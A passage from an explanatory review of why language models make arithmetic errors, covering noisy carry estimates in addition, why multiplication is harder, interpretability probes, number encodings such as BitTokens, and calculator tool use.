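With σ = 0.05 and Φ = 1.51, the estimate would have to be off by almost ten standard deviations to change the carry, which practically never happens. If Φ is 1.96, an error of 0.04 is enough, and the chance of a wrong carry is 21%. If Φ is exactly 2.00, the chance is 50%, because any underestimate gives a carry of 1. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

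The researchers saw this pattern when Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems. The curve with σ = 0.05 fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80), and at the position they studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed similar patterns. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. The first and last digits of the answer fitted the pattern less well. The "noise" is an inaccuracy that varies from one sum to another. It isn't random in the usual sense, because the model always chose its most likely token and would give the same answer if it repeated a sum.

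To test whether the model uses something like Φ, Wen and colleagues changed its final-layer vectors. They took sums with the same digit total in a column, averaged the vectors separately for carries of 1 and 2, and shifted individual vectors along the line between the two averages. When Φ was 1.62 or 2.36, it took a shift of about 0.5 on their scale to change the digit the model wrote. When Φ was 1.96 or 2.00 and the model had chosen the wrong digit, shifts of 0.1 and 0.3 were enough to correct it.

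They also used the idea to correct mistakes as the model wrote. One probe read the last digit of the column's own sum from the model's vector, and another read the carry potential. If the first probe reads 5 and the second reads 1.51, the carry is 1 and the digit should be 6. If the model is about to write 7, the program replaces it with 6. If the second probe reads 1.96, the program accepts either 6 or 7, because it allows for an error of 0.1 and the carry could therefore be 1 or 2.

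This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. The program fixed 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones alone. With no allowance for error, it fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that fewer answers were completely correct than without the program. With the best allowance, 0.12, the share of completely correct answers rose from 28.1% to 33.0%.

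The experiment shows that the model's vectors often contain enough information to correct a wrong digit. It is weaker evidence for the carry potential, because a single probe that predicted the correct digit directly did almost as well (89.13%). In a further test, Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they supplied the true carry and took only the column sum from a probe, but only 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and took the carry from a probe. They conclude that the carry is the main bottleneck.

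### How the explanations fit together

The close carries that Bie and colleagues counted are exactly the cases in which the carry potential is near 1. When a model adds two numbers, let T be a column's total, including any carry it has received, and let f be the fraction left over from the columns to its right. The carry potential of the next column to the left is then

$$\Phi=\frac{T+f}{10},\qquad 0\le f<1$$

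Φ lies between 0.9 and 1 if T is 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if T is 10. With a noise level of 0.05, almost all carry errors would occur when Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and a model would get about 20% of close carries wrong. A model that gets only 2% wrong would have a noise level of about 0.005. Φ varies among close carries, but over many random sums the errors could still look like independent events with a fixed probability p.

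The lookahead and noise explanations agree on most sums but differ on some. Here is the chance of a wrong first digit under each of them, with σ = 0.05:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | One-digit lookahead | Noisy quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | about 0% |
| 140 + 251 | 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 140 + 260 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

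The noise explanation accounts for Mistral's and Gemma's partial success when the tens digits add up to 9 better than guessing does. Noise of σ = 0.05 gives an average accuracy on random sums of this type of 69% when the ones digits produce a carry and 76% when they don't. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, and Gemma 81% and 86%. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and from digits in the middle of long answers.

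Sums like 140 + 260, where the tens digits add up to exactly 10, would be a sharper test because they should be easy if the lookahead explanation is right and as hard as possible if the noise explanation is. Mistral and Gemma were almost always right when the tens digits added up to 10 or more, but that doesn't rule out noise. In a random set of 100 such sums, the tens digits would add up to exactly 10 in only about 20, and noise with σ = 0.05 would cause only about three errors in the whole set. Testing several hundred sums like 140 + 260 would show which explanation is closer.

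Neither explanation covers misalignment, which was the more common mistake for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The explanations also may not apply to other operations, since *Close enough?* (2026) found a different pattern of errors in multiplication.

A longer chain of carries doesn't always make a sum harder. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model from different stages of training. All three got between 96.8% and 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain that didn't occur. These figures include answers with written steps, so they don't measure what the models can do in a single pass. Some sums with long chains were easier than more varied sums with shorter ones, perhaps because the models recognised a regular pattern in the digits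 and didn't have to track each carry.

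## Why is multiplication harder than addition?

In a sum of two numbers, each column contains one pair of digits and receives a carry of at most 1. In a product, a column can contain many pairs, and the carries can be much larger. Here is 47 × 36, worked out column by column from the right:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
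| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product of 36 and 47 is 1,692. Its tens digit depends directly on two digit pairs, 3 and 7 and 6 and 4, and on a third, 6 and 7, through the carry. The hundreds digit depends on all four pairs. If 47 becomes 48, the product is 1,728 and the hundreds digit changes from 6 to 7.

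In general, number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. The total t in column k is the sum of its digit products and the carry r from the column before:

$$t_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=t_k\bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{t_k}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The answer digit cₖ therefore depends on every pair of digits with i + j ≤ k. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, and the carries grow too. They are largest when every digit is 9, which gives a carry of 9n − 1 for two n-digit numbers:

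| Digits in each number | Digit pairs | Pairs in the fullest column | Largest carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 89 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 179 |

When adding two numbers, the digits one column to the right are enough to determine the carry about 90% of the time. They aren't enough in the middle columns of a four-digit multiplication, because the column to the right may receive a carry of 17 or more.

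Adding the partial products is harder for a model than computing them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) includes a tiny model's attempt at 983 × 43. The model wrote out all six partial products correctly, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9. It then had to add them in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### What ordinary training misses

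In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. They wrote all numbers backwards so that the model didn't have to produce the leading digit before working out the carries. After training on 80,800 examples, the model got about 81% of individual digits right, but only about 1% of whole products. A model with 12 layers did no better.

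The model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. Only the errors in those four digits remained, and further training didn't reduce them. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves. When they changed one input digit at a time, the middle digits of the model's answer didn't respond to every input digit they should depend on.

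The number of pairs in a column may not be the only reason why middle digits are hard. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit, where no column has more than one pair. These models also learned the digits from both ends inwards, whatever order they wrote them in.

### Removing the written steps

A model with the same two layers can learn the task if its training examples start with written steps that are gradually removed. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this method. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408 (again with all digits backwards). The researchers then delete the first token of the steps from the training examples, train further, delete the next token, and continue until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage, the model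 must compute a little more internally, while the remaining steps still show it what to compute. Deleting the steps from the end worked less well.

With GPT-2 small and 808,000 training examples for each length, Deng and colleagues got these accuracies for answers without written steps:

| Digits in each number | Ordinary training | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
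| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

At 11 digits, the model could no longer manage with all the steps removed, but it got more than 70% of the products right when some were kept.

Bai and colleagues used the same method on their two-layer model, which then got 100% of four-digit products right, and looked at how it did so. In the first layer, each head attends to just one pair of digits at a time, and the result stays in the residual stream at that position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. These are some of the positions it uses for the hundreds digit, c₂:

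| Position | Digit pairs stored there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ |

The first three pairs belong to the hundreds column, and the last two are needed for the carry. Before it writes anything, the model can store pairs at b₀ and b₂, using these positions in the question as working memory.

An attention head can't multiply the two digits it attends to, because it only adds their weighted value vectors. Plotted in three dimensions, the outputs form clusters, one for each value of one digit. Within each cluster, the values of the other digit form a smaller copy of the same shape. The output therefore identifies the pair of digits, and later parts of the model can use it to compute the pair's contribution to the answer. The final vectors also represent digits as waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, as larger models do. The model that failed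 had no obvious pattern of this kind.

A linear probe could read the column total t much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. This suggested a more direct remedy. Bai and colleagues went back to ordinary training, without written steps, and added a second penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\cdot\text{average of }(z_k-t_k)^2$$

where z is an estimate of the column total that a linear function computes from the output of a second-layer head, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For 47 × 36, the targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. With this extra signal, the two-layer model got 99% of four-digit products right. The remedy works only for multiplication, because someone has to know which intermediate values to supply. But it is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the same small network succeeds once training tells it what to collect.

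### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication depends on distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a row and ask for the answer at once. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits.

Wei works with binary numbers and puts the product of every pair of bits into a grid, with one row for each bit of a and one column for each bit of b. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. Whenever a cell in that column contains 2 or more, it passes a carry to the cell below. Here is that column for 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary:

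| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 8 + 1 = 9. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours, so a very small network can learn the rule. Wei trained one with 321 parameters on numbers of two to six bits. It then made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

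This shows that a network doesn't need to connect distant digits directly to multiply. But the small network starts with a grid that already contains the product of every pair of bits, so it only has to add and carry. It is trained on the correct result of each step, much as a language model is when it learns from written steps. It can also apply its rule as many times as necessary, which was 4,106 times for the longest numbers. A language model that has to answer at once receives the digits in a row and has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it still has to handle the long-range dependence between digits.

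The layout alone isn't enough either. Wei gave the same grid to a transformer with 6,625 parameters. It learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when it had to apply the rule repeatedly, it failed on numbers longer than those in training. Mohsenvand got a language model to multiply in small local steps, but a separate program kept track of its place and showed it three cells of a worksheet at a time.

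A much smaller change of layout can help an ordinary transformer. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer models on a million four-digit products, without written steps or extra penalties. They trained only one model without spaces between digits, and it got 1% of products right. The three models trained with a space token between digits got 78%, 80% and 89% right.

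The model seems to work out the carry at the space before each answer digit. Satariyan and colleagues took two problems with the same sum of digit products in the thousands column but different carries into it, 5 and 10. When they copied the vector at the space before that digit from one run into the other after the fifth of the six layers, the model wrote the digit that fitted the other carry in 84% of cases. The spaces also give the model more positions to compute with and may help it line up the digits, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

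### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

The errors that remained in Satariyan and colleagues' models were almost always off by one, like carry errors in addition. Small pretrained models make other kinds of mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five such models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers, and asked for the answers directly.

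Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even). Random errors would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. When the ones digit was wrong, its parity matched 89.8% of the time, but this is less informative because most products are even and the model tends to write even digits there.

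The model may therefore represent a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. This would make sense if it stores digits as waves, since the wave with period 2 is the hardest to misread. Parity is also simpler to work out, because the model only needs to know whether each number being added is odd or even. In the tens column of 47 × 36, the total is 24 + 21 + 4. Even plus odd plus even is odd, so the digit must be odd. Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the models to test this.

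In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, compared with about 20% for random wrong digits. An error of one always changes whether a digit is odd or even, so these columns show the opposite pattern. Only the longest products have digits in these columns, so the percentages come from fewer cases.

The noise account of addition, in which errors cluster where the carry is nearly a whole number, didn't fit these results. For two-digit products, its best fit to Qwen3.5-2B's error rates had an R² of −1.74, which is worse than predicting the same error rate everywhere. One likely reason is that the account covers only mistakes in the carry, and in multiplication the model can also get the digit products or their sum wrong.

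The odd-even pattern varied a lot between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits that matched odd or even | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma show no effect. Tokenization doesn't explain this, because Gemma uses single-digit tokens, as Qwen does, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama made no difference. Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate for a pattern to appear, although Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on those problems still matched.

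### Can transformers multiply?

"Transformers can't multiply" can mean three things, each with different evidence: that no weights would let them do it, that training doesn't find such weights, or that the models people use get products wrong.

Suitable weights exist for short numbers, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer model has them. For longer numbers, the width a model needs depends on how precisely it stores its internal values. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per value, the width needed for multiplication grows faster than any power of the length n. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a width proportional to n² is enough. Addition is easier in both cases, since a width proportional to n² is enough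 at fixed precision and a constant width is enough at the higher precision. Adding up a long list of numbers is also infeasible at fixed precision, which again suggests that the hard part of multiplication is the adding.

Whether training finds the weights depends on the set-up. Bai and colleagues' ordinary training failed almost completely, but GPT-2 small reached 29% on four-digit products with ten times as many examples. Deng and colleagues also list MathGLM-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit products without writing steps. These results and the effect of the spaces rule out a general claim that ordinary training can't find a solution.

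*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found that the accuracy of widely used models falls steadily as the "arithmetic load" rises. This load is the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to about 50% accuracy near a load of 70, slightly above the load for two four-digit numbers without zeros (64). Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only near 360, at about ten digits per number, but it wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

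The strongest models of late 2026 do even better when they reason before answering. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each got all 120 products right, including 20 with two 20-digit numbers. Mistral Large 4 got seven of those 20 right and gpt-oss-120b got three. They missed the others mostly because they ran out of tokens. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 digit pairs, while adding two 300-digit numbers involves only 300, yet the four models with perfect scores on products each got one or two of 20 such sums wrong. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but multiplication no longer looks harder than addition per step when a model can write the steps down.

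## What makes a model's numerical answers more reliable?

A model that has to answer a calculation immediately gets one pass through its layers for each token of the answer. People have tried to improve its answers by letting it write out the steps, giving it numbers in a form that is easier to calculate with, or having another program do the arithmetic. These methods differ a lot in the resources they require, and each leaves different errors.

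### Writing out the steps

In 58,467 + 41,585, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. A model that writes the calculation out from the right never has to predict that far ahead:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7, 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 6, 8 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
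| Thousands | 8, 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 5, 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the first digit, so the answer is 100,052. Each row depends only on two digits and a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, compared with 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

To measure how much written steps help, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. These are GPT-5's results with its reasoning set to the lowest and highest levels:

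| Task | Correct, lowest | Tokens | Correct, highest | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |

The researchers told the models not to use tools but couldn't verify that the commercial ones complied, so they treat these scores as upper limits.

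Writing more tokens doesn't always make a model's answers more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 11,901 tokens per multiplication and got 42.2% right, while gpt-oss-120b used 1,820 and got 87.2% right. A very small model may be unable to follow the reasoning steps. In Mohsenvand's test of long sums and products, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of 220 problems when it answered directly and only 3 when it reasoned first.

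The table above also leaves out two things the model has to do: find the right two digits in the prompt for each row, and copy the written digits into the answer in reverse order at the end. Even a correct calculation can lead to a wrong answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), includes a solution to a word problem about flowers in which every step is correct and the last gives 5, but the final answer is 6.

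Small error rates add up over many steps. If a mistake in any column spoils the answer and mistakes are independent, a model that gets 95% of 1,000-digit sums right can make only about one mistake in 20,000 columns. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 such sums right, which puts it roughly at this level. It solved 217 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems, more than any of the other nine language models.

### Steps that one can test completely

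Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, solved all 220 problems. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same small model that got almost all of them wrong without help. A separate program lays the problem out on a worksheet and gives the model an image of three cells and the name of the operation. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves to the next cells. The model sees nothing from earlier steps beyond what it is given at each step.

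This makes it possible to test every case. For addition, each of two cells contains one of ten digits or is blank, and there is either a carry or none, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. All the operations together have 2,446. Mohsenvand proved that a model that is right on every view is right on numbers of any length, as long as the surrounding program works correctly. The model was right on 12 of the 2,446 views before training and on all of them after. After training, the right token's logit was always at least 3.02 higher than any other token's, so small rounding differences between computers can't change the output.

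Ordinary written reasoning can't get such a guarantee from testing, because each step can also read all the earlier ones. To prove this, Mohsenvand describes a model that looks up every step correctly but has one harmful attention head. If the right token normally leads by R logits, the head raises the wrong one by

$$\frac{4Rk}{e^{c}+n}$$

where n is the number of tokens so far, k is how many of them are of a certain kind, and c is a constant. Suppose the longest test has 100 tokens and eᶜ is 305. Even if every token is of the harmful kind, the head adds at most 400/405 of R, so the model passes every possible test. At 102 tokens it can add 408/407 of R, and the model makes a mistake. Real models may not have such a head, but no finite set of tests can rule it out.

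The guarantee covers only the arithmetic steps. It is also fairly slow to use, as a typical division to ten decimal places took seven seconds on a laptop.

### One token per number

Thousands of tokens for one multiplication is a lot, especially if it is only a small part of a longer problem. Kreitner and colleagues want models to calculate in a single pass, with each number as one token. They list nine requirements for such an encoding:

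| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Token efficiency | Every number takes one token |
| Uniqueness | Each value has exactly one encoding, which can be converted back |
| Structure | The encoding reflects the order of numbers and the distance between them |
| Scale invariance | It covers the necessary range of sizes and precisions |
| Normalisation | It keeps its information when the model rescales its vectors |
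| Numerical stability | It stays accurate when the model calculates with few bits |
| Continuity | It changes smoothly with the value |
| Robustness | Small errors don't change the number it decodes to |
| Arithmetic | A network can learn to calculate with it |

An early attempt, xVal from 2023, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. Because models rescale their vectors, xVal must scale all values to between −5 and 5, which leaves too little precision. FoNE, a later method, builds the vector from sine and cosine waves, like those models develop by themselves. It meets the first eight requirements and makes addition easy, because the angles add up. But Kreitner and colleagues show that multiplication has no similar shortcut. A network would have to recover the digits from the waves, multiply them, and convert the result back into waves.

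Their own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit format in which computers normally store decimal numbers:

$$v=(-1)^{s}\times 1.b_{51}b_{50}\dots b_0\times 2^{E-1023}$$

The sign s takes one bit, the exponent E takes 11, and the digits after the binary point take 52. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its sign bit is 0, its exponent is 1,025 (10000000001 in binary) and its remaining bits are 101 followed by zeros. Each bit becomes one entry in the token's vector. To make division easier, the encoding also includes the bits of 1/v. When the model predicts a number, an extra layer reads all 64 bits of the result from the final vector at once.

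6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and −3 is −1.5 × 2¹. To multiply them, a network can add the exponents to get 3 and multiply 1.625 by 1.5 to get 2.4375. Because 2.4375 is more than 2, the network halves it and raises the exponent to 4. The signs differ, so the answer is −1.21875 × 2⁴ = −19.5. Multiplying the fractions still involves many pairs of digits, but the product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1, which is easier to learn than a multiplication table.

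BitTokens doesn't fully meet the continuity requirement. In binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. If the right answer is 7, training penalises 8 for four wrong bits and 3 for only one, although 8 is closer.

Kreitner and colleagues trained a model with 117 million parameters on text and several numerical tasks at once, using each encoding in turn:

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
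|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

These results also depend on how the model is trained. Without a training schedule that started with easy problems, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385 on a measure of how many leading digits are right. BitTokens also did much worse at averaging a list of numbers than ordinary tokens for groups of digits (0.534 compared with 0.976). Averaging takes several operations, and a model that writes its answer in several tokens gets several passes to complete them.

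A more cautious approach keeps the ordinary digits and adds information to them. In 2024, McLeish and colleagues added positional embeddings for digits, while another method, NumeroLogic, put a digit count before each number. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* puts an extra token before each number, and a small network computes this token's embedding from the number's value. When the model writes a number, the value isn't available yet, so the model has to predict the embedding. Training it to do so takes two passes per example, which doubles the computation.

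In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on numbers of up to seven digits, the value token raised average accuracy across all tasks from 68.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, but accuracy on finding remainders fell slightly. NumeroLogic had the lowest overall accuracy, at 63.3%, but the highest accuracy on multiplication, at 54.5%. Giving the model a number's size seems to help, but the model still needs a way to calculate the digits.

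BitTokens and the value token have been tested only in small models, which is probably one reason developers still use ordinary tokens. Kreitner and colleagues also point out that a commercial model would need a reliable way to find numbers in text, handle different notations, and write its answers with the right precision and format. For example, 3.5 and 3.50 have the same value and so the same BitTokens encoding, but a price list needs 3.50. Written reasoning and calculators need no change to the tokenizer.

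### Handing the calculation to a program

A calculator can multiply two long numbers exactly, but the model still has to call it, give it the right calculation and copy the result correctly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying the result.

Word problems add another source of error. Mohsenvand trained a version of Sketchpad's model to call the worksheet during a conversation. It made 98.9% of the calls it should have made but wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. Its accuracy on new school word problems was also 5.8 points below the original model's, partly because it did worse on problems where it didn't call the worksheet.

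Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate needing a tool from benefiting from it. A model needs the tool if it can't solve the problem alone. The benefit is

$$\Delta=\text{score with the tool}-\text{score without it}$$

which can be negative. They gave a calculator to six open models and GPT-5.5. On plain multiplications, several models called it for almost every problem, including those they could solve alone.

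They also trained a probe on each open model's final-layer vectors to predict whether it needed the tool. The next table compares the models' own decisions with the probe's on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with very large numbers:

| Model | Correct, own decisions | Calls | Correct, probe's decisions | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65% | 31% | 67% | 27% |
| Gemma3-27B | 56% | 94% | 59% | 29% |
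| Mistral3.1-24B | 51% | 5% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 2% | 97% | 10% | 86% |

Llama often failed to use the calculator properly, and its score rose from 2% to 14% when the researchers limited it to calling the tool on 20% of problems. For Mistral, the probe increased the number of calls and made the results worse. Accurately predicting when a model needs help is therefore not enough if the model uses the tool badly. The 512-token limit on the models' output may have made the calculator look less useful than it is.

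*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same overuse with a wider range of tools. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, such as 235 × 48. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but often on tasks where the models needed them. For each reduction of one call per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to consider first whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call.

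A probe did better here too. Given one task that a model could solve alone and one that it couldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked well among tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it wasn't just detecting large numbers or other signs of difficulty. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the opening sentence of each reply, which stated whether the model needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%.

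### A calculator inside the network

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, avoid the external call by building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. It works in three steps:

1. When the user's message ends, a small network reads the vectors after an early layer and extracts the digits of both numbers and the operation.
2. A fixed program on the graphics processor calculates the result. It has no weights to train.
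3. Another small network adds the result to the vectors of the following tokens. It can also leave them unchanged if the text doesn't call for arithmetic.

Ordinary training can't adjust the first network, because the calculator works with whole digits and blocks the training signal. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained that network separately on examples labelled with the correct numbers and operation. The finished model correctly solved 98% to 99% of the problems, including multiplication, on a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. The added components have only 17 million parameters and don't require the model to write out its steps.

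In these experiments, the calculator ran only once per problem and the wording was simple. A problem with several operations would need several runs, and the model would have to extract the right numbers each time. The calculator's arithmetic is exact, so the remaining errors must come from reading the problem or writing the answer, as they do with an external calculator.

### Why models that prove theorems can still get sums wrong

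AI systems have solved open research problems. *Close enough?* mentions several Erdős conjectures and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, yet the small models in its experiments often got short multiplications wrong. Those models had to answer directly, in at most ten tokens and without tools, while systems that do research mathematics usually have far more time and help.

*AutoformBench* (2026) shows how extensive help from tools can be. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and used a tool to compile their code in every run. In almost all runs, they also tested code interactively. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the library of existing results about 50 times per 100 turns.

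Tools also help the strongest models when the task is to construct a mathematical object rather than prove a theorem. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each did better with tools on 62 of 69 problems and equally well on the other seven. One problem is to find as many strings of length 64 as possible, using three symbols, so that any three of the strings have three different symbols at some position. GPT-6 Astra found 59,049 strings without tools and 177,147 with them.

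Checking changes the effect of mistakes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 5% of attempts, but a program recognises correct proofs. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

The checker rejects the failed attempts, about 95 of the 100, so they do no harm. But in a long calculation without a checker, a single mistake in any step can make the final answer wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers in the same form as its correct ones, so a user would have had to add the numbers again to notice the errors.
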